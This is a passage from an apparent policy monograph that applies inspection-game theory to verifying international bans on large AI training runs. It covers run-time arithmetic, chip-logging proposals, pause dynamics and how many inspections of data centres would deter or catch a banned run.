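The threshold is a share of the periods, so a shorter critical time requires proportionally more inspections. With S/G = 3 and β = 0.1, the inspector must inspect more than 27.8 per cent of the periods, which takes 4 inspections for a critical time of one month and 11 for a critical time of ten days.

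If there are no false alarms, the inspector can choose its dates without estimating S/G, as in the delay games. Inspecting each period with probability k/L is best whether or not the operator complies.

The inspector also has some freedom in how it draws the dates, because only each period's probability of inspection matters. With four inspections in twelve months, it can draw one of three equally likely timetables: months 1, 4, 7 and 10; months 2, 5, 8 and 11; or months 3, 6, 9 and 12. Each month then has a 1/3 probability of inspection. This method works only if inspections are hidden from the operator, since an operator who saw the first one would know the dates of the others.

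### How false alarms can make deterrence impossible

False alarms had little effect on deterrence in the delay games but can have a large effect here. Canty and colleagues assumed that a false alarm reduces the operator's payoff by F only if it occurs before he violates. Once the violation has succeeded or the inspector has caught it, the game ends, with no further inspections. An operator who complies all year therefore expects to lose kαF, while one who violates in the first period avoids all false alarms.

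The inspector has to respond by inspecting more often early in the year. Its probability of inspecting falls by the same factor from each period to the next:

x = 1 − αF/[(1 − β)(S + G)]

The operator can be brought to comply only if two conditions hold together:

- (1 + kαF/G) × x^L > 1
- kαF < (1 − β)S − βG

The upper condition sets a minimum number of inspections, as the threshold without false alarms did, and the lower condition sets a maximum. The right-hand side of the lower condition is the operator's average loss if he violates in the first period and an inspection is certain to follow. If he would lose more than that from false alarms in a year in which he complies, he prefers to violate at once, even though he will probably be caught.

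In the monograph's example, G and S are both 19, F is 1, α is 1/4 and β is 1/16. These values make the right-hand side of the lower condition 16.6. Each inspection lowers an honest operator's payoff by 0.25, so honesty stays the better choice only up to 66 inspections. The table compares this limit with the number the inspector needs.

| Periods | Needed without false alarms | Needed with false alarms | Most the operator will tolerate |
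|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 | 33 | 66 |
| 120 | 65 | 101 | 66 |
| 140 | 75 | 128 | 66 |

With 50 periods, 33 inspections deter a violation. The inspector can inspect at the end of the first period with a probability of 78 per cent, falling to 55 per cent for the last. With 120 or 140 periods, no number of inspections deters, because the inspector would need more than an honest operator will put up with. By the same formulas, deterrence is impossible from 89 periods onwards.

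An inspection that raises a false alarm one time in four is very poor. If the false alarm probability α were 5 per cent and all else stayed the same, 70 inspections would be enough to deter a violation in the game with 120 periods, only five more than with no false alarms. Deterrence fails in the example because it combines frequent false alarms with a large number of inspections.

It also depends on who pays for alarms after a violation. Avenhaus and Krieger solved the game again on the assumption that every inspection in the interval takes place and can raise a costly false alarm, even after a violation. The operator can then no longer avoid the alarms by violating early. The inspector goes back to inspecting each period with probability k/L, and the operator complies if

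k/L > G/[(1 − β)(S + G) − αF]

In the example, the inspector has to inspect in about 54 per cent of the periods, however many there are, so deterrence takes 65 inspections when there are 120 periods and 76 when there are 140. Avenhaus and Krieger consider the original assumption more realistic in most cases, because inspections serve no purpose once the inspector has lost the game. But an inspectorate could make the other assumption true by continuing its inspections whatever happens.

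### A short average delay can mean late detection

Diamond's schedule for one hidden visit gives the shortest expected delay but never inspects after 0.632 t0. An operator who starts a violation at that point always succeeds if his critical time is shorter than the remaining 0.368 t0. In a one-year period, he can start on day 231 and has 134 days left, enough to complete any violation that takes up to four months.

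Suppose the interval consists of ten periods, each one critical time long, and still ends with an inspection. That final inspection always detects a violation that starts in the tenth period in time. The inspector can make its one interim visit at the end of one of the other nine periods, chosen at random with equal probability, which gives a 1/9 chance of detecting a violation in any of them in time. No schedule guarantees a higher chance, because the operator can also pick one of the nine periods at random.

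The table compares three schedules, each against the operator's best reply on the measure in question.

| Schedule for the interim visit | Expected delay (periods) | Chance of timely detection |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the end of period 5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Probabilities that minimise the expected delay | 4.0 | 0 |
| Equal probability for periods 1 to 9 | 5.0 | 1/9 |

The inspection probabilities that minimise the expected delay rise from 1/9 for the first period to 1/4 for the sixth. The probability for the seventh is close to zero, and the inspector never comes at the end of the eighth or ninth. An operator with a deadline would start a violation in one of those last two periods. If the inspector instead chooses each of the nine periods with equal probability, the operator faces the same risk in all of them, but the expected delay is one period longer.

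An inspector who cares about both aims can toss a coin to choose between the lower two schedules in the table. This keeps the expected delay to four and a half periods and the chance of timely detection at 1/18 or more. But even the full 1/9 chance deters a violation only if the sanction is more than eight times the gain, so with one visit and such a short deadline, deterrence depends almost entirely on the size of the sanction.

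The conflict disappears when the inspector has enough visits. Evenly spaced inspections at the end of every period leave no room for a violation to succeed, and they keep delays short. A study in a nuclear-materials journal compared three broad classes of random schedules on both criteria. It found that, for timely detection, simple periodic inspections are best if the inspector has adequate resources. Otherwise, the inspector should keep the possible inspection times at fixed intervals and use each with a fixed probability, which agrees with the k/L rule.

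The study found that no schedule in two of the three classes had a shorter average time to detection than periodic inspections. This cannot be true of every random schedule, because Diamond's beats periodic inspections when the operator can't see the visits. The finding is consistent with the games in which the operator can see the visits, where surprise does not shorten the expected delay.

Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States started with the targets an inspectorate has to meet. Lu and Teichmann, in *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections*, designed random inspections that meet set requirements for timeliness and detection probability with less inspection effort and less disturbance to the plant. Lu, in *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time*, did the same for unannounced inspections that can begin at any moment, and emphasised that the model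 requires neither a new concept of timeliness nor an "average" detection time.

### When the operator can count the inspections

The deterrence threshold assumes that the operator commits to a plan in advance. If he sees the inspections, he can wait until the inspector has used them up. Dresher studied this situation in 1962. In his game, the inspector decides in each period whether to use one of its remaining inspections, and the operator decides at the same time whether to violate. The operator may violate at most once, and an inspection detects a violation only if both occur in the same period.

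Dresher scored an undetected violation as a gain of 1 for the operator and a detected one as a loss of 1. In 1971 Höpfinger let the gain and loss differ in size and dropped the assumption that one player's loss is the other's gain. Even a detected violation is worse for the inspector than compliance, because it shows that the inspections failed to deter.

With two periods, one inspection and no errors, the operator's payoffs are as follows.

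| Operator | Inspector uses its inspection in period 1 | Inspector saves it for period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violates in period 1 | −S | G |
| Waits | G | 0 |

If the inspector comes in period 1, an operator who has waited can violate safely in period 2. If not, the operator knows that the inspection will be in period 2, so he complies. He therefore never loses by waiting. The inspector makes him indifferent between waiting and violating in period 1 by inspecting in period 1 with probability G/(2G + S). The operator's expected gain is then G²/(2G + S), which is positive however large the sanction is. With S = 3G, he can expect to gain G/5, whereas with hidden inspections he would lose G on average by violating, so he would comply.

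For more periods, theorists work backwards from the end, because after each period the players face a smaller game of the same kind. Let C(L, i) be the number of ways to choose i periods out of L, and define

f(L, k) = C(L, 0)(S/G)^k + C(L, 1)(S/G)^(k−1) + … + C(L, k)

The inspector inspects in the first period with probability f(L − 1, k − 1)/f(L, k), and the operator's expected gain is G × C(L − 1, k)/f(L, k). After each period, the inspector uses the same formula with the periods and inspections that remain. If an inspection misses a violation with probability β, the operator's loss S becomes (1 − β)S − βG, his average loss from violating in a period with an inspection.

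Consider an example with 12 monthly periods, four inspections, S/G = 3 and β = 0.1. If the inspections are hidden, the operator expects to lose 0.2 G by violating. If he can see them, he expects to gain 0.19 G. The inspector then inspects in the first month with a probability of 23 per cent instead of 33, to avoid using up the four inspections too soon.

More inspections quickly reduce the operator's expected gain, to 3 per cent of G with six inspections and 0.2 per cent with eight. The gain stays above zero unless there is an inspection every month, so in theory only complete coverage deters him. In practice, the cost of preparing a violation, which the model leaves out, would probably outweigh a gain of 0.2 per cent of G.

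Seeing the inspections helps the operator only because he is free to give up on violating. Suppose he has to violate exactly once, like the smuggler in Thomas and Nisgav's 1976 customs game, who has to cross a strait on one of L nights. If he waits too long, he may be left with only nights on which customs officers are certain to be there. With k inspections, the chance of one on the night he chooses is k/L, whether or not he can see the earlier inspections.

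Avenhaus and Krieger found that the same thing happens when inspections are so unreliable, or sanctions so weak, that he would violate even in a period when an inspection is certain. This holds when β is greater than S/(S + G), as in the example where S/G and β are both 0.1. He then violates at some point whatever he sees, so he could just as well pick the period in advance.

### Several violations

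Dresher's operator violates at most once, except in a variant in which he violates as often as he can. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves the game for any number of intended violations, each with its own reward. Its example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the theft that completes the amount needed for a bomb is worth the most. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation, but the operator keeps the rewards from earlier ones.

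Von Stengel proved that the inspector does not need to know how many violations have already succeeded. This is useful because in practice it cannot know what happened in a period it did not inspect. The best probability of inspecting depends only on the number of periods and inspections left, and is the same as in the game with a single violation. If no further violations are coming, the inspector's choice has no effect, so it can always act as if one were still to come.

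In a year of 12 periods with four perfect inspections and a penalty three times the reward for a violation, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 21 per cent, however many violations the operator plans. The operator expects to gain 0.15 times the reward if he plans one violation, 0.25 times if he plans two, and 0.37 times if he violates as often as he can. Further violations add only modestly to his gain because each one risks detection, which ends the game.

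The result depends on assuming that the penalty is always the same multiple of the reward at stake. Von Stengel showed that without this assumption, the inspector's best probabilities would depend on how many violations the operator still intends. The assumption does not suit the bomb example very well, because real governments would probably punish a state caught at its first theft. If only the last theft brings a reward, the model attaches no penalty to an earlier one, so the state would lose only the chance to continue.

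### Announcing the probabilities

The inspector also benefits from leadership in these games, which means publicly committing to its inspection probabilities, for example by letting a roulette wheel decide in each period whether it inspects. Maschler showed this for a single violation, and von Stengel extended the result to several. The operator, though indifferent between violating and complying, then complies as long as any inspections remain. After that, he violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations he intends.

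His expected gain is the same as before, but the inspector no longer catches anyone and loses much less. In the same year with four perfect inspections and one intended violation, if the inspector considers a detected violation half as bad as a successful one, its expected loss falls from 0.82 to 0.15 times the loss from a successful violation. The 0.15 is the probability that it uses its fourth inspection before the last month.

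The fixed number of inspections causes this remaining weakness. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead prescribe an overall frequency, together with a public random device. If the inspector comes each month with probability 1/3, independently of earlier months, the operator learns nothing about the next month's risk by counting past inspections. When β = 0.1, the chance of timely detection is 30 per cent in every month, and with S/G = 3 the operator complies even though he sees every inspection.

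The drawback is an unpredictable workload. The average is still four inspections a year, but about one year in fifteen would have seven or more, and about one in 130 would have none. The inspectorate has to keep enough staff for the busy years, and the inspected state has to accept more than four inspections in some years.

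## How long a prohibited training run takes

Some proposals for international agreements on AI would ban training runs above a certain size. A training run produces an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to process a large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. If an operator secretly starts a banned run, the critical time is how long it takes to produce a usable model. This corresponds to the conversion time of nuclear material but is easier to calculate, because the speed of the chips is public.

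### Operations, chips and utilisation

The calculation needs four quantities:

run time = operations needed / (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Utilisation is the share of the chips' advertised speed that the run reaches. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and sometimes break down.

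Suppose a run needs 10^26 operations, and the operator has 100,000 chips that can each perform up to 10^15 operations per second and run at 35 per cent utilisation. The cluster then performs 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations per second, and the run takes about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days.

The utilisation figure is an assumption. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 500 large clusters, assumes 40 per cent, which would shorten the run to 29 days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has utilisation estimates for only 22 models, and among those, utilisation rises by about 10 per cent a year.

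The speed of 10^15 operations per second is close to that of Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The table uses the H100 figure, again with 35 per cent utilisation.

| Cluster | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
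|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5.7 years | 570 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 33 days | 9.2 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 8 hours | 33 days |
| 700,000 H100s | 1.1 hours | 4.8 days |

Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, and the first row shows why they consider this safe. The last row represents a cluster about the size of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, as Epoch AI estimates it. The times in that row are probably too short, because a single run spread over so many chips is likely to use them less efficiently. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so an operator whose training method tolerates the lower precision could halve all the times in the table.

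### How long real runs have taken

Epoch AI's table of training runs lists the duration and the number of operations, some of them estimates, for models up to July 2025. The last column here gives how long the same number of operations would take on 100,000 H100s.

| Model (developer, publication) | Operations (10^24) | Duration in days | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 0.31 | 15 | 2.5 hours |
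| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 21 | 95 | 7 days |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute, September 2023) | 3.8 | 180 | 1.3 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind, December 2023) | 50 | 100 | 17 days |
| MegaScale (ByteDance and Peking University, February 2024) | 3.9 | 21 | 1.3 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, July 2024) | 38 | 89 | 13 days |
| Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | 350 | 90 | 117 days |
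| EXAONE 4.0 (LG, July 2025) | 2.7 | 133 | 22 hours |

GPT-4 and Grok 3 both took about three months to train, although Grok 3 needed 17 times as many operations. Developers seem to decide how long they are willing to wait and then make the run as large as their chips allow. Falcon-180B took 180 days and MegaScale took 21, although they needed almost the same number of operations.

The documented length of a training run is therefore a poor guide to the critical time. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned clusters were about ten times as powerful as the largest training runs required. A developer that put its whole cluster on one run could, at best, finish a 90-day run in nine days. Ordinary developers have little reason to do this, since the other chips can serve customers or run experiments. An operator who fears an inspection has reason to finish as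 soon as possible, though he may instead use fewer chips, which are easier to hide, and accept a longer run. To be safe, an inspector should plan for the shortest run that the operator's chips permit.

Training runs also have a practical maximum length, because beyond some point a developer does better to wait for improved chips and algorithms and start later. Epoch AI puts this maximum at about nine months, with a range of 6 to 14. It also found that the training time of the largest language models grew by a factor of 1.4 a year after 2020, and projected that it would reach the maximum around 2027. Runs grew longer because developers made them larger. The time needed for a run of a given size has fallen, which leaves inspectors less time to detect one.

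### Faster clusters and better algorithms

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the performance of the leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and early 2025, as the number of chips per cluster and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. In March 2025 the largest cluster they knew of, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and could perform 2 × 10^20 operations per second. At 35 per cent utilisation, it would complete 10^26 operations in 17 days. If the trend continued, the leading cluster of June 2030 would be a hundred times as fast and could do the same work in four hours. Pilz and colleagues doubt that the trend can continue unchanged, because such a cluster would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

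Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, or one every 1.3 days. The original run took 95 days. The calculation assumes that the runs happen in parallel, so a single run using the whole site could take somewhat longer than 1.3 days. Lee expects another Microsoft site to be capable of over 225 such runs a month, or one every three hours, by the end of 2027.

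Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed for a model of given ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used the results of 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on one scale of capability. Among models that a developer trained by the same method at different sizes, capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of operations. The slope of this line, k, shows how much extra computation helps. They attributed the remaining progress, Δb a year, to better algorithms. The number of operations needed for a given capability then falls each year by a factor of

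e^(Δb/k) = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends exponentially on k, which Ho and colleagues could measure only for three generations of Meta's Llama models. The first two generations give factors of 5 and 4. The third gives 20, which they are suspicious of but had no strong reason to exclude. With the statistical uncertainty included, the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. For the models with the most efficient algorithms at each date, they estimate a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Epoch AI used a factor of 3 to calculate the longest sensible run. Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large runs, which they did not have enough data to test.

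The next table applies these factors to the 33-day run for one year. It is arithmetic on past trends, not a forecast.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Same cluster one year later | Cluster 2.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 days | 13 days |
| 3 times | 11 days | 4.4 days |
| 6 times | 5.5 days | 2.2 days |
| 9 times | 3.7 days | 1.5 days |
| 50 times | 16 hours | 6 hours |

Whether better algorithms shorten the critical time depends on what the agreement bans. All the rows apply to a ban on models above a certain capability, but only the first applies to a ban on runs above a fixed number of operations, because better algorithms don't shorten a run of 10^26 operations. They can, however, let a legal run produce a model that was out of reach when governments chose the limit. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), such a limit works only if advanced models require large,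 monitored clusters and models below the limit are not dangerous. Methods for training one model across many small sites threaten the first condition, and algorithmic progress threatens the second.

An agreement could slow both trends by restricting the supply of chips and research on algorithms. Either restriction would itself need verification.

### The clock during a pause

If countries stop developing AI but keep building data centres, the critical time continues to fall. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower progresses by doing its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

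Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after honoring the pause for a year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months, although the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. If inspectors aimed to find any cheating within ten months, that would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

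The effect on deterrence is the same as in a critical-time game. Gan assumes that monitoring uncovers a secret programme at a constant average rate of m findings a month. If w is the time in which a discovery is still useful, the chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−mw). A country complies if

m × w ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

where T is its payoff from a breakout that nobody answers, C its payoff from mutual restraint and R its payoff from an open race. With Gan's values of 3.2, 2.5 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.383. Deterrence therefore always requires a 32 per cent chance of timely detection, but the monitoring needed to achieve it doubles over two years as w shrinks.

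In the example, monitoring is expensive, and both countries prefer an open race once w falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but only 10.9 months if computing power doubled every three months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement to begin at the original monitoring cost.

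Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not predictions. Growth in computing power directly shrinks w, but an agreement that also limited the number of chips would slow this. Gan's example also treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in the same calibration a follower that overtakes the paused leader still loses the race to the most advanced AI after the leader restarts.

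### How a training run differs from diverted material

A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes nuclear weapons and AI as "more different than alike", but notes one similarity that makes both easier to control. Both require scarce physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for weapons and advanced chips for AI. The inspection games also depend on several other assumptions that hold for nuclear material but fail, at least partly, for a training run.

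When a state diverts plutonium, the final inspection detects it because the plutonium is missing from the store. A banned training run leaves every chip in place and ready for legal work, so an inspector who counts the chips at the end of the year learns nothing about what they were used for unless the data centre has kept records he can trust. The perfect final inspection in the delay games therefore has no direct counterpart for training runs.

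**The operator can interrupt the run.** Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, so that they can resume after a fault, and an operator can resume a banned run the same way. A state can also interrupt the conversion of plutonium, but the material remains missing from the store, whereas a paused run leaves only a saved file. If an inspector checks only what the chips are doing during the visit, the miss probability β could be high for visits that the operator can anticipate. Pausing does delay the operator. The 33 days in the formula are days of computing, so he may need much longer to finish the run.

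**An unfinished model is already useful.** Half a training run produces a model that may be almost as good as the finished one, whereas half a significant quantity of plutonium does not make half a bomb. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, halving the number of operations lowers capability by about 0.168 × ln 2 = 0.12 units. The best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so the loss equals about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. A run that inspectors stop on day 26 of 33, with 80 per cent of the work complete, would lose less than one month of progress. These figures are rough because they treat a half-finished large model as if it were a finished small one.

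The operator's gain thus accumulates throughout the run, as in a delay game, rather than all at once on the last day. It grows fastest early on, because each doubling of the operations adds the same amount of capability. The gain may still jump if a model becomes dangerous at some particular level, but nobody knows where that level is. Scher and colleagues give this uncertainty as a reason to set limits cautiously.

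Timely detection also deters less if the operator can keep a checkpoint. Suppose that a detected violation still leaves him with half the gain G. The operator then complies only if

k/L > 1/[(1 − β)(0.5 + S/G)]

The 0.5 replaces the 1 in the earlier threshold. With 12 periods, S equal to G and β = 0.1, the inspector needs nine inspections instead of seven. If S is three times G, four inspections are still enough.

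**The operator can start from an existing model.** Developers usually pre-train a model on a very large amount of data to teach it general patterns, then post-train it for particular tasks. Scher and colleagues would allow only 10^23 operations for post-training, a tenth of their limit for a whole run, and they count any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. On 1,000 H100s, 10^23 operations take 3.3 days, and on 100,000 they take less than an hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that much of the danger will probably come from post-training existing models, or from simply using them.

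Just as the conversion time depends on the form of the diverted material, the critical time for an AI agreement depends on the best model the operator already has. That model may be one that anyone can download, so a country without an AI industry does not have to start from scratch.

**A finished model can't be taken back.** Inspectors who discover diverted plutonium late can still recover it if the state has not yet hidden or used it. A model's weights are a file, and a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once the operator has copied the file, seizing the data centre or deleting the original does not undo the violation. Governments can punish him after a late discovery but can't take away his gain, so the final inspection helps only if he fears the punishment. The same problem arises before the run ends if he copies checkpoints.

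### When a run counts as finished

The critical time depends on what the agreement is supposed to prevent. The table lists the possible critical times for the 33-day run of 10^26 operations, under an agreement that bans runs above 10^24. The fourth row assumes that post-training needs a tenth as many operations as pre-training, which is an invented figure.

| The violation succeeds when | Time since the start |
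|---|---|
| The run passes the legal limit of 10^24 operations | 8 hours |
| The operator has a checkpoint from halfway through | 17 days |
| Pre-training is complete | 33 days |
| Post-training is complete | 36 days |
| The developer releases the model | Weeks or months later |

The legal limit is the easiest point to define, but an operator gains little by passing it, and no schedule of visits could catch him within eight hours. Release is the easiest to observe but the least useful as a deadline, because a government could already be using the model for cyber operations, or a company for research. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement of a model. The three middle rows of the table mark points closer to the real danger, and the halfway checkpoint is the safer basis for planning if an unfinished model could already do harm.

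The start of the run is also open to interpretation. Denain and Wu point out that the final training run is only the last step in a long process. Before it, developers run experiments at various scales, generate artificial data and train models they never release. If inspectors could recognise this preparation, they would have more time than the formula suggests. But much of it resembles legal research, and an operator can do a good part of it before the agreement takes effect. The formula therefore assumes that the preparation is already complete, as the IAEA's conversion times do.

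Whichever definition an agreement adopts, access, analysis, decision and response have to fit inside the critical time, as they do for nuclear material. If these steps take a total of 14 days (again an invented figure), the 33-day run leaves 19 days for detection, and a year contains 19 periods instead of 11. If the operator's cluster becomes 2.5 times as fast, the run takes 13 days and finishes before governments can respond, even if inspectors discover it in the first hour.

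## Inspecting data centres before a run is finished

Proposals for verifying AI agreements differ on how late inspectors may find a banned run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, would let them find it up to a month after it ends. Scher and colleagues would continuously monitor every large group of chips.

### What the proposals say about timing

Shavit's plan relies on records made by the chips themselves. During a training run, each chip holds a piece of the model in its memory. Firmware, the basic software built into the chip, would copy that piece at random moments, about once every ten days, and keep a hash of it, which is a short code calculated from a file that practically no other file would produce. The operator would store the copies, along with a transcript of the run that includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors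 would later pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the operator for a transcript that explains them. Shavit thinks a convincing fake transcript would be very hard to make, because a different run would have left different numbers in the chip.

The aim is a 90 per cent chance of finding any large run within 30 days of its end. This takes few inspections, because a large run uses so many chips that a small random sample will probably include one of them. If an operator owns 100,000 chips, inspectors have to check 60 a year to find a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, and 771 a year to find one of 10^25. Shavit also estimates that 232 inspectors could look for runs of 10^25 operations among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

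Under this plan, inspectors might learn of a 33-day run 63 days after it began. Shavit assumes that an operator will break the rules only if he can still appear to comply. Even late discovery deters such an operator, but not one who is willing to be caught once he has the model.

To find a run before it ends, Shavit suggests looking for runs a fraction of the size and sampling chips on a rolling basis. A low legal limit also helps, because the 33-day run passes a limit of 10^24 operations after eight hours, and any copy made after that is evidence of a violation. If an operator with a million chips secretly uses 100,000 of them, then at Shavit's recording rate inspectors have to check 98 chips on day 3, 36 on day 10 or 23 on the last day for a 90 per cent chance of finding an incriminating record. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, about four per working day,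 so a team of nine could check 36 chips in a day.

Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, set time limits for most steps.

| Step in the draft agreement | Time |
|---|---|
| Verification of how declared clusters use their chips | Continuous |
| Journey from an international airport to any declared cluster | Within 12 hours (given as an example) |
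| Access to a suspected site after the call for an inspection | Within 24 hours |
| Notice before anyone moves AI chips | At least 14 days |
| Updates to the register of chips | At least every 90 days |
| First register, with all larger clusters in declared sites | Within 120 days of the agreement's start |

Under the draft, the coalition's technical body can choose among inspectors on site, cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic to monitor declared sites, so there are no visits to schedule. American and Chinese inspectors must approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in writing before it starts. If the technical body cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

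Monitoring is weaker at the start of the agreement. An operator could complete three 33-day runs in the 120 days before the first register is due. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative, in which states declare sites with more than 100,000 chips within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. This would bring the fastest sites under monitoring before they could finish a run. Smaller sites could be declared later because they are slower, with 10,000 H100s needing about 330 days for 10^26 operations. But Scher and colleagues warn that stages might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

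*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends combining automatic reports from chips, usage records from cloud companies, audits of major data centres and inspections of suspected sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, physical inspections can often replace technical methods that do not work yet.

Gan's model of a pause does not include inspection visits, but it shows the effect of a slow response. The limit of 18.9 months in the main example assumes that the leading country can restart its own programme as soon as it discovers cheating. The limit falls to 14.8 months if restarting takes one month, and to 10.9 months if it takes two.

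### The delay each tool leaves

Verification tools differ in what they can find and in how soon somebody learns of it.

| Tool | What it can find | When inspectors know |
|---|---|---|
| Visit without records | A run in progress during the visit | When a visit coincides with the run, possibly never |
| Seal or tamper-evident log | Anything since the last reading | At the next reading |
| Live sensor | Events as they happen | After transmission and analysis |

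Without records, inspectors can see only what is at the site when they visit. They can count chips, trace cables and see which programs are running. The draft agreement allows officials to watch a suspected site during the 24 hours before access, and to search people and vehicles that leave. That makes it hard to remove chips, but the operator can still pause the run and load a legal job before the inspectors come in.

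Seals and tamper-evident logs solve this problem because they preserve evidence between inspections. A broken seal on a network cable stays broken, and a log still shows a run that the operator paused or finished weeks ago. Reading the logs at the end of the year therefore covers the whole year's training runs, as the final inspection does for plutonium. But a violation goes undetected until someone reads the logs. The logs also have to be genuine. Shavit notes that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, though usually not without visible damage, so inspectors still have to examine some chips.

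Live sensors remove the wait for a reading. In one version of Shavit's plan, each chip sends its hashes to a server that the inspectors trust, and the chip cannot continue until the server confirms receipt. With 100,000 chips recording once every ten days, a hash would arrive about every nine seconds. But inspectors can't use a hash until the operator supplies a matching transcript and somebody checks it, so the agreement would need a deadline for the operator's reply. With a 30-day deadline, the 33-day run would be nearly finished before the operator had to answer.

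Suppose again that access, analysis, decision and response take 14 days in total. If inspectors read the logs every 30 days, they may need up to 44 days to stop a run, which is too late for the 33-day run. Weekly readings reduce the maximum to 21 days, and a live sensor reduces it to about 14.

Only a faster response can shorten the delay further. Scher and colleagues propose switches on the chips that would let the agreement's Executive Council disable them remotely. This would almost eliminate the response time, but the Council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country could block a decision against itself. Scher and colleagues also expect that secure on-chip controls need another two to five years of development, and that fitting them to existing chips could take one or two years more.

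### Four visits a year against a 33-day run

The figures below are new illustrations, not published estimates. They apply the formulas of the inspection games to one data centre with 100,000 H100s over a 365-day year. They assume the data centre keeps reliable logs, so each visit finds any banned run since the previous visit.

In the delay game, the expected delay is 73 days with four visible visits and 42 days with four hidden ones. In both cases, inspectors would on average discover the run after it had finished. Six hidden visits reduce the expected delay to 29 days, but, as at the spent fuel store, an average within the deadline does not guarantee detection in time. With four hidden visits, an operator who starts on day 323, the last possible date for a visit, has 42 days until the final inspection, nine more than he needs to finish the run.

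The operator will notice most visits to a data centre. The inspectorate can still hide an inspection if the records have already left the site and it decides in secret which of them to analyse. This could work where analysis is the scarce resource, for example if inspectors rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to check that he described them correctly.

The critical-time game divides the year into 11 periods. If each inspection misses a run with probability 0.1, four hidden inspections have a 33 per cent chance of finding the run in time. If an operator would lose three times as much by being caught as he would gain by succeeding, his expected loss from violating is 0.31 times that gain, so he complies. Four inspections would also just reach the 32 per cent chance required under Gan's payoffs.

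If the operator can see the inspections, four inspections are no longer enough, because he can expect to gain 0.15 times the value of success. If a public random device instead triggers an inspection with probability 4/11 in each period, the chance is again 33 per cent in every period.

The next table compares the 33-day run with an 11-day run, which the same data centre could finish if better algorithms cut the number of operations to a third. The middle column subtracts the 14 days needed after detection. The miss probability is 0.1 except in the last row, where every visit finds the run.

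| | 33-day run | 33-day run, 14 days to respond | 11-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days left for detection | 33 | 19 | 11 |
| Periods in a year | 11 | 19 | 33 |
| Chance that four hidden inspections are in time | 33% | 19% | 11% |
| Hidden inspections that deter if S/G = 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Hidden inspections that deter if S/G = 1 | 7 | 11 | 19 |
| Visible interim visits that keep every gap shorter than the days left | 11 | 19 | 33 |

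Eleven evenly spaced visits a year leave gaps of about 30 days, just short enough to catch the 33-day run before it finishes. Catching the 11-day run takes 33 visits a year, which is so close to constant presence that a resident inspector may be simpler. If governments need 14 days to respond, no number of visits can detect an 11-day run early enough for them to act before it finishes.

In these figures, deterring a violation takes much less monitoring than preventing one. Four hidden inspections deter the operator in the first column, but if he tried anyway, he would succeed two times out of three. In Gan's example, monitoring that is just strong enough to deter takes about 31 months on average to find a secret programme, so the programme would succeed 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring. Even with the most monitoring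 that both countries would pay for, a cheater would succeed 51 per cent of the time.

### Where the games stop working

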